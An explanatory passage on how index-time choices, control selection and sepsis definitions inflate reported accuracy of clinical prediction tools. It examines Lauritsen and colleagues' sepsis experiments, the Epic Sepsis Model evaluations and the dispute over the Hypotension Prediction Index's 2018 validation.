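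In the mammography study, the researchers set each system's threshold on data with early cases and late controls, so that the system would detect as many cancers as radiologists did. When they applied those thresholds to the representative data, two systems found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, while the third found more cancers and raised more false alarms. A hospital therefore could not have corrected all three systems by moving their thresholds in the same direction.

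## Sepsis alarms

A sepsis alarm is useful only if it sounds early, so researchers who test one need to know when each patient's sepsis began. They work this out afterwards from cultures, antibiotics and organ scores, as they did for Ruth Hale. Once every case has an onset time, they can easily choose when to run the model by counting back 6 or 12 hours.

That onset time depends on what clinicians do. Hale's onset is recorded at hour 80 because a doctor took a culture then, but the doctor had already ordered extra blood tests at hour 77. An alarm at hour 79 would count as a warning one hour before onset, although the ward would have learned nothing new from it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and suggested when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time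 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Early treatment carries no risk in a written case, and every patient described had sepsis, so the figure may overstate how soon clinicians would act on a ward. Even so, a model that runs six hours before onset may often warn doctors about patients they would already want to treat.

Researchers who count back from onset must also assign an onset time to patients without sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues note that Barton and colleagues picked a random time during the stay, while Futoma and colleagues matched controls to cases. Counting back 12 hours from discharge put Tom Birch's prediction at hour 88, but using Hale's onset time would put it at hour 68. Such choices can change a score considerably, as they did in Do and colleagues' Boston data.

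### Four index rules on the same admissions

Lauritsen and colleagues compared rules for choosing the index time on 19,976 Danish hospital admissions, 6.25% of them with sepsis. The inputs were 19 blood tests and six vital signs from the 12 hours before the index time. One version of the data had a single row per admission, indexed 12 hours before onset for cases and 12 hours before a random time for controls. The other three used rules that a hospital could follow in real time, and labelled a row positive if sepsis began within the next 12 hours.

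The researchers trained five algorithms on each version. The table shows three, including the one with the highest AUROC under each rule. Extra trees averages many decision trees grown partly at random, while XGBoost builds trees one after another, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Index rule | AUROC, extra trees | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
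| 12 hours before onset | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.752 |
| Every 6 hours | 0.566 | 0.756 | 0.703 |
| Every 6 hours once the SOFA score is above zero | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.684 |
| At each early warning score | 0.719 | 0.779 | 0.735 |

The best count-back model had an AUROC of 0.906, while the best models under the live rules had 0.756, 0.747 and 0.779. Counting back also gave the largest precision-recall area and the smallest calibration error. Lauritsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the count-back model has little or no clinical value.

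The best models' scores differed by about 0.15 between the two methods, but the difference varied widely by algorithm. XGBoost scored only 0.02 lower with predictions every six hours than with counting back, while extra trees scored 0.34 lower and went from first place to last. Easier test rows can't be the whole explanation, since they would have helped XGBoost too. Extra trees may have learned poorly from the six-hourly data because positives were extremely rare.

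The best count-back model scored highest even though all its cases were 12 hours before onset, the outer limit of the other models' prediction window.

The researchers tested each model under the rule they had used to train it, so this experiment does not measure a train-test mismatch, though they point out that a developer can train under one rule and test under another. Their results show how much a published score can depend on the index rule, but not how far the 0.906 would have fallen if the same trained model had run every six hours. Sherman and colleagues made that kind of comparison for low potassium.

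#### How the ratio changes the alarms

The four versions of the data contained very different shares of positive rows. If there are r negative rows for each positive one, then

PPV = sensitivity / [sensitivity + r × (1 − specificity)].

Suppose an alarm has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity under every rule. Counting back gives 15 negatives per positive, so the PPV is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.5), or 35%. Predicting every six hours gives 750 negatives per positive, so the PPV is 0.8 / (0.8 + 75), or 1%.

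| Index rule | Negatives per positive | PPV | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset | 15 | 35% | 2 |
| At each early warning score | 244 | 3.2% | 31 |
| Every 6 hours once the SOFA score is above zero | 483 | 1.6% | 60 |
| Every 6 hours | 750 | 1.1% | 94 |

The ratio of 1 to 15 is the share of admissions with sepsis, because each admission supplied one row. In this calculation, a hospital that ran the model only when staff calculated an early warning score would have a third as many false alarms per true alarm as one that ran it every six hours. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would change too, because the rule for when to run the model also changes which patients and hours the model evaluates.

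#### High oxygen as a sign of sepsis

Lauritsen and colleagues also examined what the models had learned, using SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input. In the count-back model, a higher blood oxygen level raised the predicted risk of sepsis. The researchers call this association wrong and suspect that it came from how they had built the dataset.

The other three models had learned a different relationship, similar in all three, which supports that suspicion. Oxygen treatment alone does not explain why only one model learned to link high readings with illness, because all four versions of the data came from the same admissions. It could explain why the two sometimes go together, since sick patients are given extra oxygen and the inputs did not include oxygen treatment. The count-back model's high AUROC did not reveal the problem.

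### What earlier studies did

Lauritsen and colleagues also sorted 19 earlier sepsis papers by method, labelling 17 "right-aligned" and two both left- and right-aligned. They defined right-aligned data as running up to a set time before the event, or to the end of the stay for controls. A reader could easily conclude that all 19 papers tested their models by counting back from onset.

The more detailed column of the table doesn't support that conclusion. Nine papers used a fixed time to onset, which means counting back from onset. Five used sliding windows, with predictions made at regular intervals. Lauritsen and colleagues' own six-hourly version shows that a hospital can do this live. Four used models that process the record step by step and update the risk each time. Researchers can score such a model at every step or only at a chosen distance from onset, and the label doesn't distinguish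 the two. The last paper made predictions in response to clinical demand.

The table is good evidence that about half of these papers counted back from the onset. The sliding-window papers need checking one by one, because researchers can also place regular windows by counting back from the onset.

*A scoping review of machine learning for sepsis prediction* (Bomrah, Uddin and colleagues, 2024) lists the prediction windows and numbers of patients in 29 studies but not their index rules, which makes the rules harder to check. An entry of "6 h" could mean that the model predicted sepsis within the next six hours, or that it ran exactly six hours before onset. The proportion of patients with sepsis is 7% in one row and 92% in another, though both rows use patients from the same public competition. The review attributes higher AUROCs to certain ways of preparing the inputs, but the index rule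 could produce differences at least as large.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company, sells hospitals electronic record systems and a sepsis model that runs inside those systems. The first version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

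In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the alarm sounded in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

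Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

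Patel and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of this version and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. They suggest that Epic's figures were higher because of overfitting, different patients, changes over time or different thresholds. They don't discuss how each study defined and timed sepsis. Later studies changed these choices one at a time, which gives some idea of how much each matters.

#### Scores from after the onset

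Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) again studied Michigan patients in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted each stay once, using its highest score before a cut-off time. They changed only the cut-off and kept the patients, the model and the definition of sepsis the same.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
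|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Removing the scores from after onset lowered the AUROC by 0.25. These scores warn a doctor of sepsis when the patient's record already meets the definition. Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions found strong performance using all the predictions from a stay. This choice of index times alone could produce a larger gap than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's, although these studies don't establish that Epic included scores from after onset.

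Record length probably also contributed to the fall, because each stay was represented by its highest score, which tends to be higher in longer records. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, but when scores were cut off at onset, the patients with sepsis typically had only five hours of them. Longer stays, as well as late scores, therefore probably inflated the 0.87, and the short records may have made the 0.62 somewhat too low.

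#### Clinicians who had already acted

In 85% of the Michigan sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Lactate often builds up in the blood during sepsis. Ignoring scores after the first of these orders lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so alarms were almost useless for predicting which patients would develop it.

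To check whether the Epic model had been relying on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model without them, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, over the same change of cut-off, probably because it had to predict earlier and with less information. The Epic model's fall was 0.06 larger, which is a rough estimate of how much it depended on signs that clinicians were already acting. The true figure could be higher, because nurses also measure vital signs more often when they are worried.

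An AUROC of 0.47 would ordinarily mean that future sepsis patients tended to score lower than other patients. Record length is a more likely explanation here, because ending the sepsis patients' records at the first order left them even less time to reach a high score. A hospital could apply this cut-off in real time if it silenced the alarm for every patient once staff placed such an order. But the paper reports order times only for patients with sepsis, and the comparison would be unfair if controls' scores continued after their own orders.

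The 2021 evaluation gives another measure of how often the alarm came too late to help. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics.

In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues that other organisations with different workflows had published on the model's benefits for patients. An alarm could help even if it rarely beats a doctor's first suspicion, for example by making a busy team act on that suspicion. The evidence of benefit is thin, though. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital system introduced the alarm. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking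 harder for sepsis may simply have recorded more mild cases, which would also lower the odds.

#### The second version and its onset times

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

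Their study covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first order for a culture, an antibiotic or a lactate test lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. The alarms were live during the study, so an alarm may have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

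Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. They too report no significant loss of performance before treatment, but their definition of onset makes this finding weaker than it appears. Their version of Sepsis-3 set onset at the time of the culture or antibiotic, so ignoring scores after those orders excluded almost no scores. When they ignored scores after the first lactate order, which was not part of the definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

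The precision-recall area also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the patient group had changed, perhaps because the researchers kept only those who had a lactate test. The fall of 0.14 therefore does not isolate how much the model relied on doctors.

#### Definitions

Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and the same scores.

| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | Median hours from arrival to onset | AUROC |
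|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. Timing may explain part of this difference, since a definition determines when sepsis begins as well as who has it. The AUROC was highest under the definition with the latest onset, which allowed the most time for measurements to accumulate, and lowest under the one with the earliest, but three definitions are too few to establish a pattern. The difference may also reflect SEP-1's criteria, which require abnormal vital signs or blood counts together with organ failure. A model can detect these more directly than a doctor's decision to take a culture.

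Studies that use Sepsis-3 can still date its onset differently. Dutta and colleagues would date Hale's onset to her culture at hour 80. Wong, Currey and colleagues dated onset to when a patient first met the full criteria, which for Hale was several hours later. An alarm at hour 82 would count as too late in the first study but as a successful early warning in the second.

#### Hospitals and their patients

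The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, according to results that Patel and colleagues obtained from the original researchers. The two hospitals with the lowest scores had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12% of admissions. A higher rate of sepsis can't by itself lower an AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients can appear to be developing sepsis when they are not.

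The choice of controls matters just as much. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Most of those patients were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The Michigan evaluations of the first version covered hospital admissions, so comparing their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 with the second version's 0.89 exaggerates the improvement.

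Wong, Currey and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring both versions on the same visits. The first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the four health systems, and the second was better at every one. The first version's AUROC of 0.84 at one system is above the range Epic had reported.

The AUCs Epic originally reported were 0.13 to 0.20 higher than Michigan's 0.63. AUCs varied by almost that much across the nine hospitals, which used the same model, and by up to 0.09 across the three definitions in tests of the second version. Differences in hospitals and definitions could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could late index times. We can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed, because Epic and Michigan differed in both their patients and their definition of sepsis.

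#### One score per stay or every prediction

The clearest evidence about index times comes from studies that evaluated the second version in two ways on the same patients. One method uses a single score for each stay, usually the highest before onset. The other checks every prediction against what happened in the next few hours. In the table, that window is eight hours for Tufts Medicine (a group of three hospitals near Boston) and 12 hours for the others. At the alarm thresholds, the second version detected about 60% of cases when each stay counted once.

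| Health system | AUROC, one score per stay | AUROC, every prediction | PPV, one score per stay | PPV, every prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.81 | 26% | 4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.84 | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.85 | 20% | 5% |

The Tufts figures come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The researchers attribute much of the 0.24 gap to using each case's highest score from the eight hours before onset. At the other four health systems, the AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.07.

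Much of the contrast may come from differences in how the studies calculated AUROC. The Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. If the other studies pooled predictions from all hours, a model could raise its AUROC just by giving higher scores early in the stay, when sepsis is most common.

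Suppose 100 patients are in hospital at hour 3 and 10 of them are about to develop sepsis, while at hour 30 only one of 100 is. A model gives every patient a score of 20 at hour 3 and 2 at hour 30. It can't separate the patients within either hour, so the AUROC for each hour is 0.5, but pooling the two hours gives an AUROC of 0.72. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and alarms were several times as common in the first two hours as later, so the method of averaging could matter a great deal there. Unlike the other four health systems, the Tufts hospitals had also not retrained the model on their own patients.

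PPV was much lower per prediction than per stay at all five health systems. Between 13% and 26% of the stays with an alarm included sepsis, but only 3% to 5% of the individual predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within the prediction window. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would have to assess or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

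Some patients develop sepsis before the second version can help them. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count was not yet available, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of all sepsis cases. At a threshold where the model detected 60% of the remaining cases, it would have detected about 42% of the total.

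## The Hypotension Prediction Index

The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial alarm for low blood pressure, is mostly about which moments its developers chose for training and testing. Unclear labels play little part, because a monitor can time a fall in blood pressure to within seconds, whereas the start of sepsis depends on how sepsis is defined.

Anaesthetists watch a patient's mean arterial pressure (hereafter "pressure"), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The index warns of *hypotension*, defined as a pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Patients who have hypotension during surgery suffer more kidney and heart damage afterwards, but researchers have not established that the low pressure causes it.

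Edwards Lifesciences sells the index as software for its bedside monitors. The software analyses the shape of the blood pressure wave, measured through a catheter in an artery or a cuff on a finger, and gives a score from 0 to 100 every 20 seconds. A higher score means hypotension is more likely, and the alarm normally sounds at 85. Edwards keeps the formula secret, but the model is a logistic regression with 23 inputs, which the developers selected from 3,022 features of the wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them.

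### The 2018 validation

Feras Hatib, of Edwards, and colleagues published the index in 2018. According to HealthDay News (2018), they developed it on the records of 1,334 patients, with 25,461 episodes of hypotension, and tested it on another 204 patients, with 1,923 episodes.

Each positive example was the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure was at that moment. The negative examples were the readings at the centre of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg and which were at least 20 minutes from any hypotension.

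The table applies these rules to five invented moments in an operation.

| Pressure now | What happens next | Place in the 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | hypotension begins in 5 minutes | positive |
| 72 | hypotension begins in 5 minutes | positive |
| 85 | pressure stays above 75, as it has for 15 minutes | negative |
| 85 | pressure dips to 70, then recovers | left out |
| 72 | pressure recovers to 80 | left out |

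A monitor in an operating theatre would show a score at all five moments. Nobody there could tell which ones to leave out, because that depends on what happens in the next 15 minutes.

On the test patients, the index had an AUROC of 0.95 five minutes before hypotension. The developers compared it with the change in pressure over the previous few minutes, but did not report how well the current pressure predicted hypotension.

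### Why every reading below 75 was a positive

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) began with a ROC curve from the 2018 paper. A ROC curve shows the sensitivity and specificity of an alarm at every possible threshold. At one threshold, the index caught more than 60% of the episodes with a specificity of about 100%, which means almost no false alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found it hard to believe that anyone could predict hypotension with such certainty.

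They traced the result to the choice of negatives. Each negative example came from the centre of a stretch in which pressure stayed above 75, so none had a current pressure of 75 or less. Positive examples could have any pressure. Every reading below 75 in the data was therefore followed by hypotension, so a model could reach 100% specificity by sounding an alarm whenever the current pressure was below 75 and ignoring the rest of the wave.

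Suppose 100 blood pressure readings come before hypotension and 100 do not. The pressure is below 75 in 70 of the first group and 30 of the second. An alarm that sounds below 75 catches 70 episodes and raises 30 false alarms. If a researcher deletes those 30 readings, the same alarm still catches 70 episodes but raises no false alarms, so its specificity rises from 70% to 100%.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated this effect with made-up pressures that they did not intend to be realistic. Deleting the negatives below 75 raised the AUROC of current pressure from 0.75 to 0.93. Much of that rise follows arithmetically from the deletion. If 70% of positives are below 75, they now rank ahead of every negative. Even if pressure ranked the other 30% no better than chance, the AUROC would be 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.85.

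There is also evidence from real patients. Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues predicted hypotension by extending a straight line through two successive pressure readings. When they restricted the negatives as the 2018 study did, the method's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

#### What the model could learn

The developers selected the training data in the same way, which could have harmed the model as well as inflating its test results. In those data, the rule "below 75 means hypotension" was always correct, so for readings below 75 the other features of the wave could only make predictions worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that the index had learned to rely almost entirely on pressure. If so, its value should follow the current pressure very closely, which other researchers could check without knowing the formula.

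#### The separate objection to case-control testing

The test would still be unrealistic if the negatives were corrected. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that most readings on a real monitor are neither five minutes before hypotension nor at the centre of a calm half-hour, so a case-control test leaves them out. The test also omits alarms followed by a dip to between 65 and 75, which belong to the missing middle described earlier. The developers had argued that such alarms do not matter much and might even be useful. A later review, however, argued that they could lead to overtreatment.

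The PPVs from these tests also have little meaning, as in any test where researchers set the ratio of positives to negatives. They are not the chance that a patient whose alarm has just sounded will develop hypotension. The 2018 study reported a PPV of 93.2% for scores above 39. Ranucci and colleagues, who tested the index during heart and blood vessel surgery, reported 12.6% for scores above 85.

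Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest instead measuring how often hypotension occurs 3 to 10 minutes after an alarm, and how often an alarm comes 3 to 10 minutes before hypotension. This counts every false alarm. They acknowledge that researchers would still have to decide what counts as a single prediction when the score changes every 20 seconds.

#### Eight later validations

By 2022, eight more studies had tested the index. Three used the 2018 selection, and three others had similarly lopsided ROC curves but did not say exactly how they chose negatives. Two studies, including one of the three that used the 2018 selection, started from alarms and looked at what followed, but did not describe how they paired predictions with outcomes.

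Ranucci and colleagues used readings from five to seven minutes before both kinds of event, so their negatives could have a low current pressure. They found an AUROC of 0.768, which is much lower than 0.95 but based on only 77 episodes.

Only one of the eight studies, published in 2020, had compared the index with current pressure. The index performed much better, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.807. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain this result. The index's ROC curve had the lopsided shape they expected from biased selection, but the curve for pressure did not, although pressure should have benefited from the same selection.

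### The developers' reply

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) answered the criticism in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, using data from nine earlier studies. The data covered 2,022 patients, most of them undergoing surgery, with 24,654 episodes of hypotension and more than four million readings. Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees, including Hatib, and most of the others had received fees or research funding from the company. Edwards also paid the journal's publication charge.

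They ran the index on the same records in two ways. In the backward analysis, they repeated the 2018 selection. In the forward analysis, they took every usable reading outside an episode of hypotension and checked whether hypotension began in the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The table shows the AUROCs for patients with an arterial catheter.

| Minutes ahead | Index, backward | Index, forward | Current pressure, forward |
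|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately whichever method is used, though they agree that the forward analysis better reflects how clinicians receive information. In their results, the blood pressure already on the monitor predicted hypotension as well as the index did. The AUROC for pressure was slightly higher at all three lead times, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

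#### How small the drop was

The AUROC fell by 0.034 at five minutes, less than readers might have expected from the simulation, and hardly changed at 10 and 15 minutes. The developers have a fair case on this point, since the backward test did not make a useless predictor look excellent.

The fall in AUROC understates the rise in false alarms. At five minutes, sensitivity was nearly the same in the backward and forward analyses (86% and 87%), but specificity fell from 95% to 84%. The share of readings not followed by hypotension that gave a false alarm therefore rose from 5% to 16%. If hypotension follows one reading in ten, the PPV is 66% in the backward analysis and 38% in the forward one.

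The forward analysis was also lenient about missed warnings, counting a miss only if the index failed to predict an episode at least two minutes ahead. If the index stays low for most of the ten minutes before hypotension and rises above the threshold for the last 200 seconds, the 10 high readings count as correct and the 20 low readings before them do not count as misses. This may be why the forward AUROC was no lower at 15 minutes than at five, although predicting further ahead should be harder. The same rule applied to pressure, so it does not undermine the comparison between pressure and the index.

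#### Whether pressure predicts itself

Davies and colleagues argue that the high AUROC for pressure is a statistical effect that appears whenever a variable predicts its own future. Pressure must pass through values such as 70 and 67 before it reaches 65. Davies and colleagues show that current heart rate predicts whether the rate will be below 60 beats per minute ten minutes later, with an AUROC of 0.973. Stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, predicts its own fall below 60 ml with an AUROC of 0.924.

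These results are a good reason not to be impressed by an AUROC of 0.93 for anything that changes slowly, and the same caution applies to the index, whose AUROC was no higher. Current blood pressure does predict later pressure, and every anaesthetist with a monitor can already see it. A predictor that does no better than current pressure adds nothing, just as a weather forecaster adds nothing by doing no better than "tomorrow will be like today", even if that forecast is usually right.

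The developers add that hypotension remains common even though monitors have shown blood pressure for years. But those monitors often sound an alarm only at 65 mmHg, when hypotension is already starting, so their record is weak evidence about an alarm set at 72 mmHg.

#### The 18% at 72 mmHg

In the forward analysis, the best pressure threshold was 72 mmHg. Davies and colleagues warn against treating every patient who reaches it. Only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so the other 82% of treatments would have been unnecessary.

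That figure covers only readings of exactly 72, but an alarm set at 72 also sounds at lower readings, where hypotension is more likely. Suppose the chance of hypotension is 18% at 72 and rises to 22%, 27%, 33%, 40%, 50% and 62% as the reading falls one point at a time to 66. If all seven readings are equally common, the alarm is right 36% of the time. A fair comparison would also need the chance of hypotension when the index has only just reached its alarm threshold.

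The 18% figure is also some of the best evidence for the original criticism. Every reading of 72 in the 2018 selection was followed by hypotension, compared with 18% in the developers' own larger data.

#### Treatments that nobody recorded

If an anaesthetist gives a drug to raise a falling blood pressure, hypotension may never occur, and a forward analysis then counts a correct warning as a false alarm. The records did not include treatments, so Davies and colleagues assumed a treatment had been given whenever a pressure below 75 mmHg rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or more than 8 mmHg in two minutes, and they excluded those periods.

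A live monitor could not make this exclusion, which depends on later blood pressure readings. The exclusion may also remove false alarms in patients who recovered on their own. However, the results were similar when the researchers excluded nothing.

Unrecorded treatment lowers the measured PPV of both alarms. It could lower the index's PPV more if clinicians saw the score and acted on it, as some did in these studies. Later studies avoided this problem by hiding the score from clinicians.

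The backward analysis does not need to identify treatments, which Davies and colleagues count as an advantage. But it avoids the problem by dropping many of the treated patients. If a patient's pressure falls to 70 and a drug brings it back up, the analysis excludes that reading because it neither precedes hypotension nor belongs to a stretch above 75.

#### Whether the index had learned only pressure

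The developers deny that the index treats every pressure below 75 as a sign of hypotension. They report that its score ranged from 7 to 98 when the pressure was 75. They also say that pressure is not one of the 23 inputs, which are all mathematical combinations of features, and that no single input dominates.

The range gives only the two most extreme scores among millions of readings, so little can be inferred from it about the typical score. Combinations of other features can also reproduce pressure when pressure itself is excluded. They attribute the backward method to the 2018 paper, and their description confirms that negatives came only from stretches with pressure above 75 mmHg.

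Pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index in their data. If that figure comes from fitting a straight line, it understates the connection, because the relationship is curved, and the remaining 23% need not reflect other information. A rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as the other rises, whatever the shape of the curve. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, report a rank correlation of 0.99 from a study of 100 patients, as Enevoldsen and Vistisen had predicted.

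#### The excluded range

Davies and colleagues also defend leaving out pressures between 65 and 75. They argue that doctors often treat a middle range of test results as uncertain, as with a blood test for heart failure, and that studies disagree about where between 65 and 75 harm to the kidneys and heart begins. They report that including these pressures did not significantly change the results.

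Excluding patients whose *outcome* is uncertain can be reasonable if the exclusion is reported. But the 2018 selection also restricted the *current* pressure of the negatives, even though that pressure was known. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 70 knows the current pressure and wants to know what will happen next.

### The index against a plain pressure alarm

Edwards' product page, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, cites a two-centre study as evidence that the index has "superior predictive ability" over commonly measured variables. Other researchers have since compared the index directly with an alarm that sounds when blood pressure falls below a fixed value.

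Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, followed the 100 surgical patients mentioned above. The index predicted hypotension within five minutes with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for current pressure. The index's alarm had a PPV of 31.9%, compared with 32.9% for an alarm set at 72 mmHg. An alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time.

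The change in pressure, which the developers had used for comparison in 2018, had an AUROC of only 0.66. It is a weak comparator because it does not account for the starting pressure. A fall of 10 mmHg from 110 is much less worrying than the same fall from 78.

#### An advantage that came from waiting

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) studied 91 patients in Amsterdam, whose clinicians could not see the index, and found one real difference between the alarms (*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*). Three of the researchers had also worked on the developers' reply.

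The Edwards monitor sounds an alarm as soon as the score reaches 85 and shows a second, full-screen alarm if the score stays there for 40 seconds. Rellum and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

| Alarm | Average warning | PPV | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, immediately | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
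| Pressure below 70, immediately | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72, immediately | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75, immediately | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The on-screen warning had a much higher PPV than any of the pressure alarms, mostly because it filtered out brief dips, which any monitor could be programmed to do. The warning appeared only after the index had stayed high for 40 seconds, while the pressure alarms sounded at the first low reading. When the researchers required pressure to stay low for 40 seconds before the 72 mmHg alarm sounded, the alarm's PPV rose to 50%, it missed 0.5% of episodes, and it gave as much warning as the index.

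Rellum and colleagues describe the index as the only well-researched tool now available for predicting hypotension, and they do not conclude that hospitals should replace it. Existing monitors don't offer a pressure alarm with a 40-second wait, and nobody has tested whether one helps clinicians.

In their data from the index in use, correct alarms came an average of two to three minutes before hypotension. The 2018 study had tested the index 5, 10 and 15 minutes before hypotension, which could lead a buyer to expect that much warning. Rellum and colleagues chose not to run a backward analysis, even with the corrected negatives that Enevoldsen and Vistisen had proposed, because the signs of hypotension develop gradually and the alarm need not sound at a fixed time before it.

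#### Why the share of true alarms varies so much

In the studies that Michard and colleagues review, the index's PPV ranges from 13% to 62%. They estimate that between one third and two thirds of alarms are false. They consider the highest PPV, from a study by Massari and colleagues, more trustworthy than most because the clinicians could not see the index. Even in such a study, clinicians can see the blood pressure and treat it, so some correct warnings still count as false.

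Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026) show in *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* that the way researchers count alarms also matters. They recorded 40 intensive care patients in Lausanne whose dialysis machines were removing fluid, a common cause of low blood pressure, and calculated the index afterwards. The outcome was either hypotension or starting or increasing a drug to support the circulation, though it was almost always hypotension.

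When every 20-second reading was counted, the index had an AUROC of 0.89, a sensitivity of 99.7% and a PPV of 54.7%. But the average pressure at the time of the correct alarms was 63.4 mmHg, already below the limit. Many of these alarms came from patients who were already hypotensive. Late scores raised the Epic Sepsis Model's results in a similar way.

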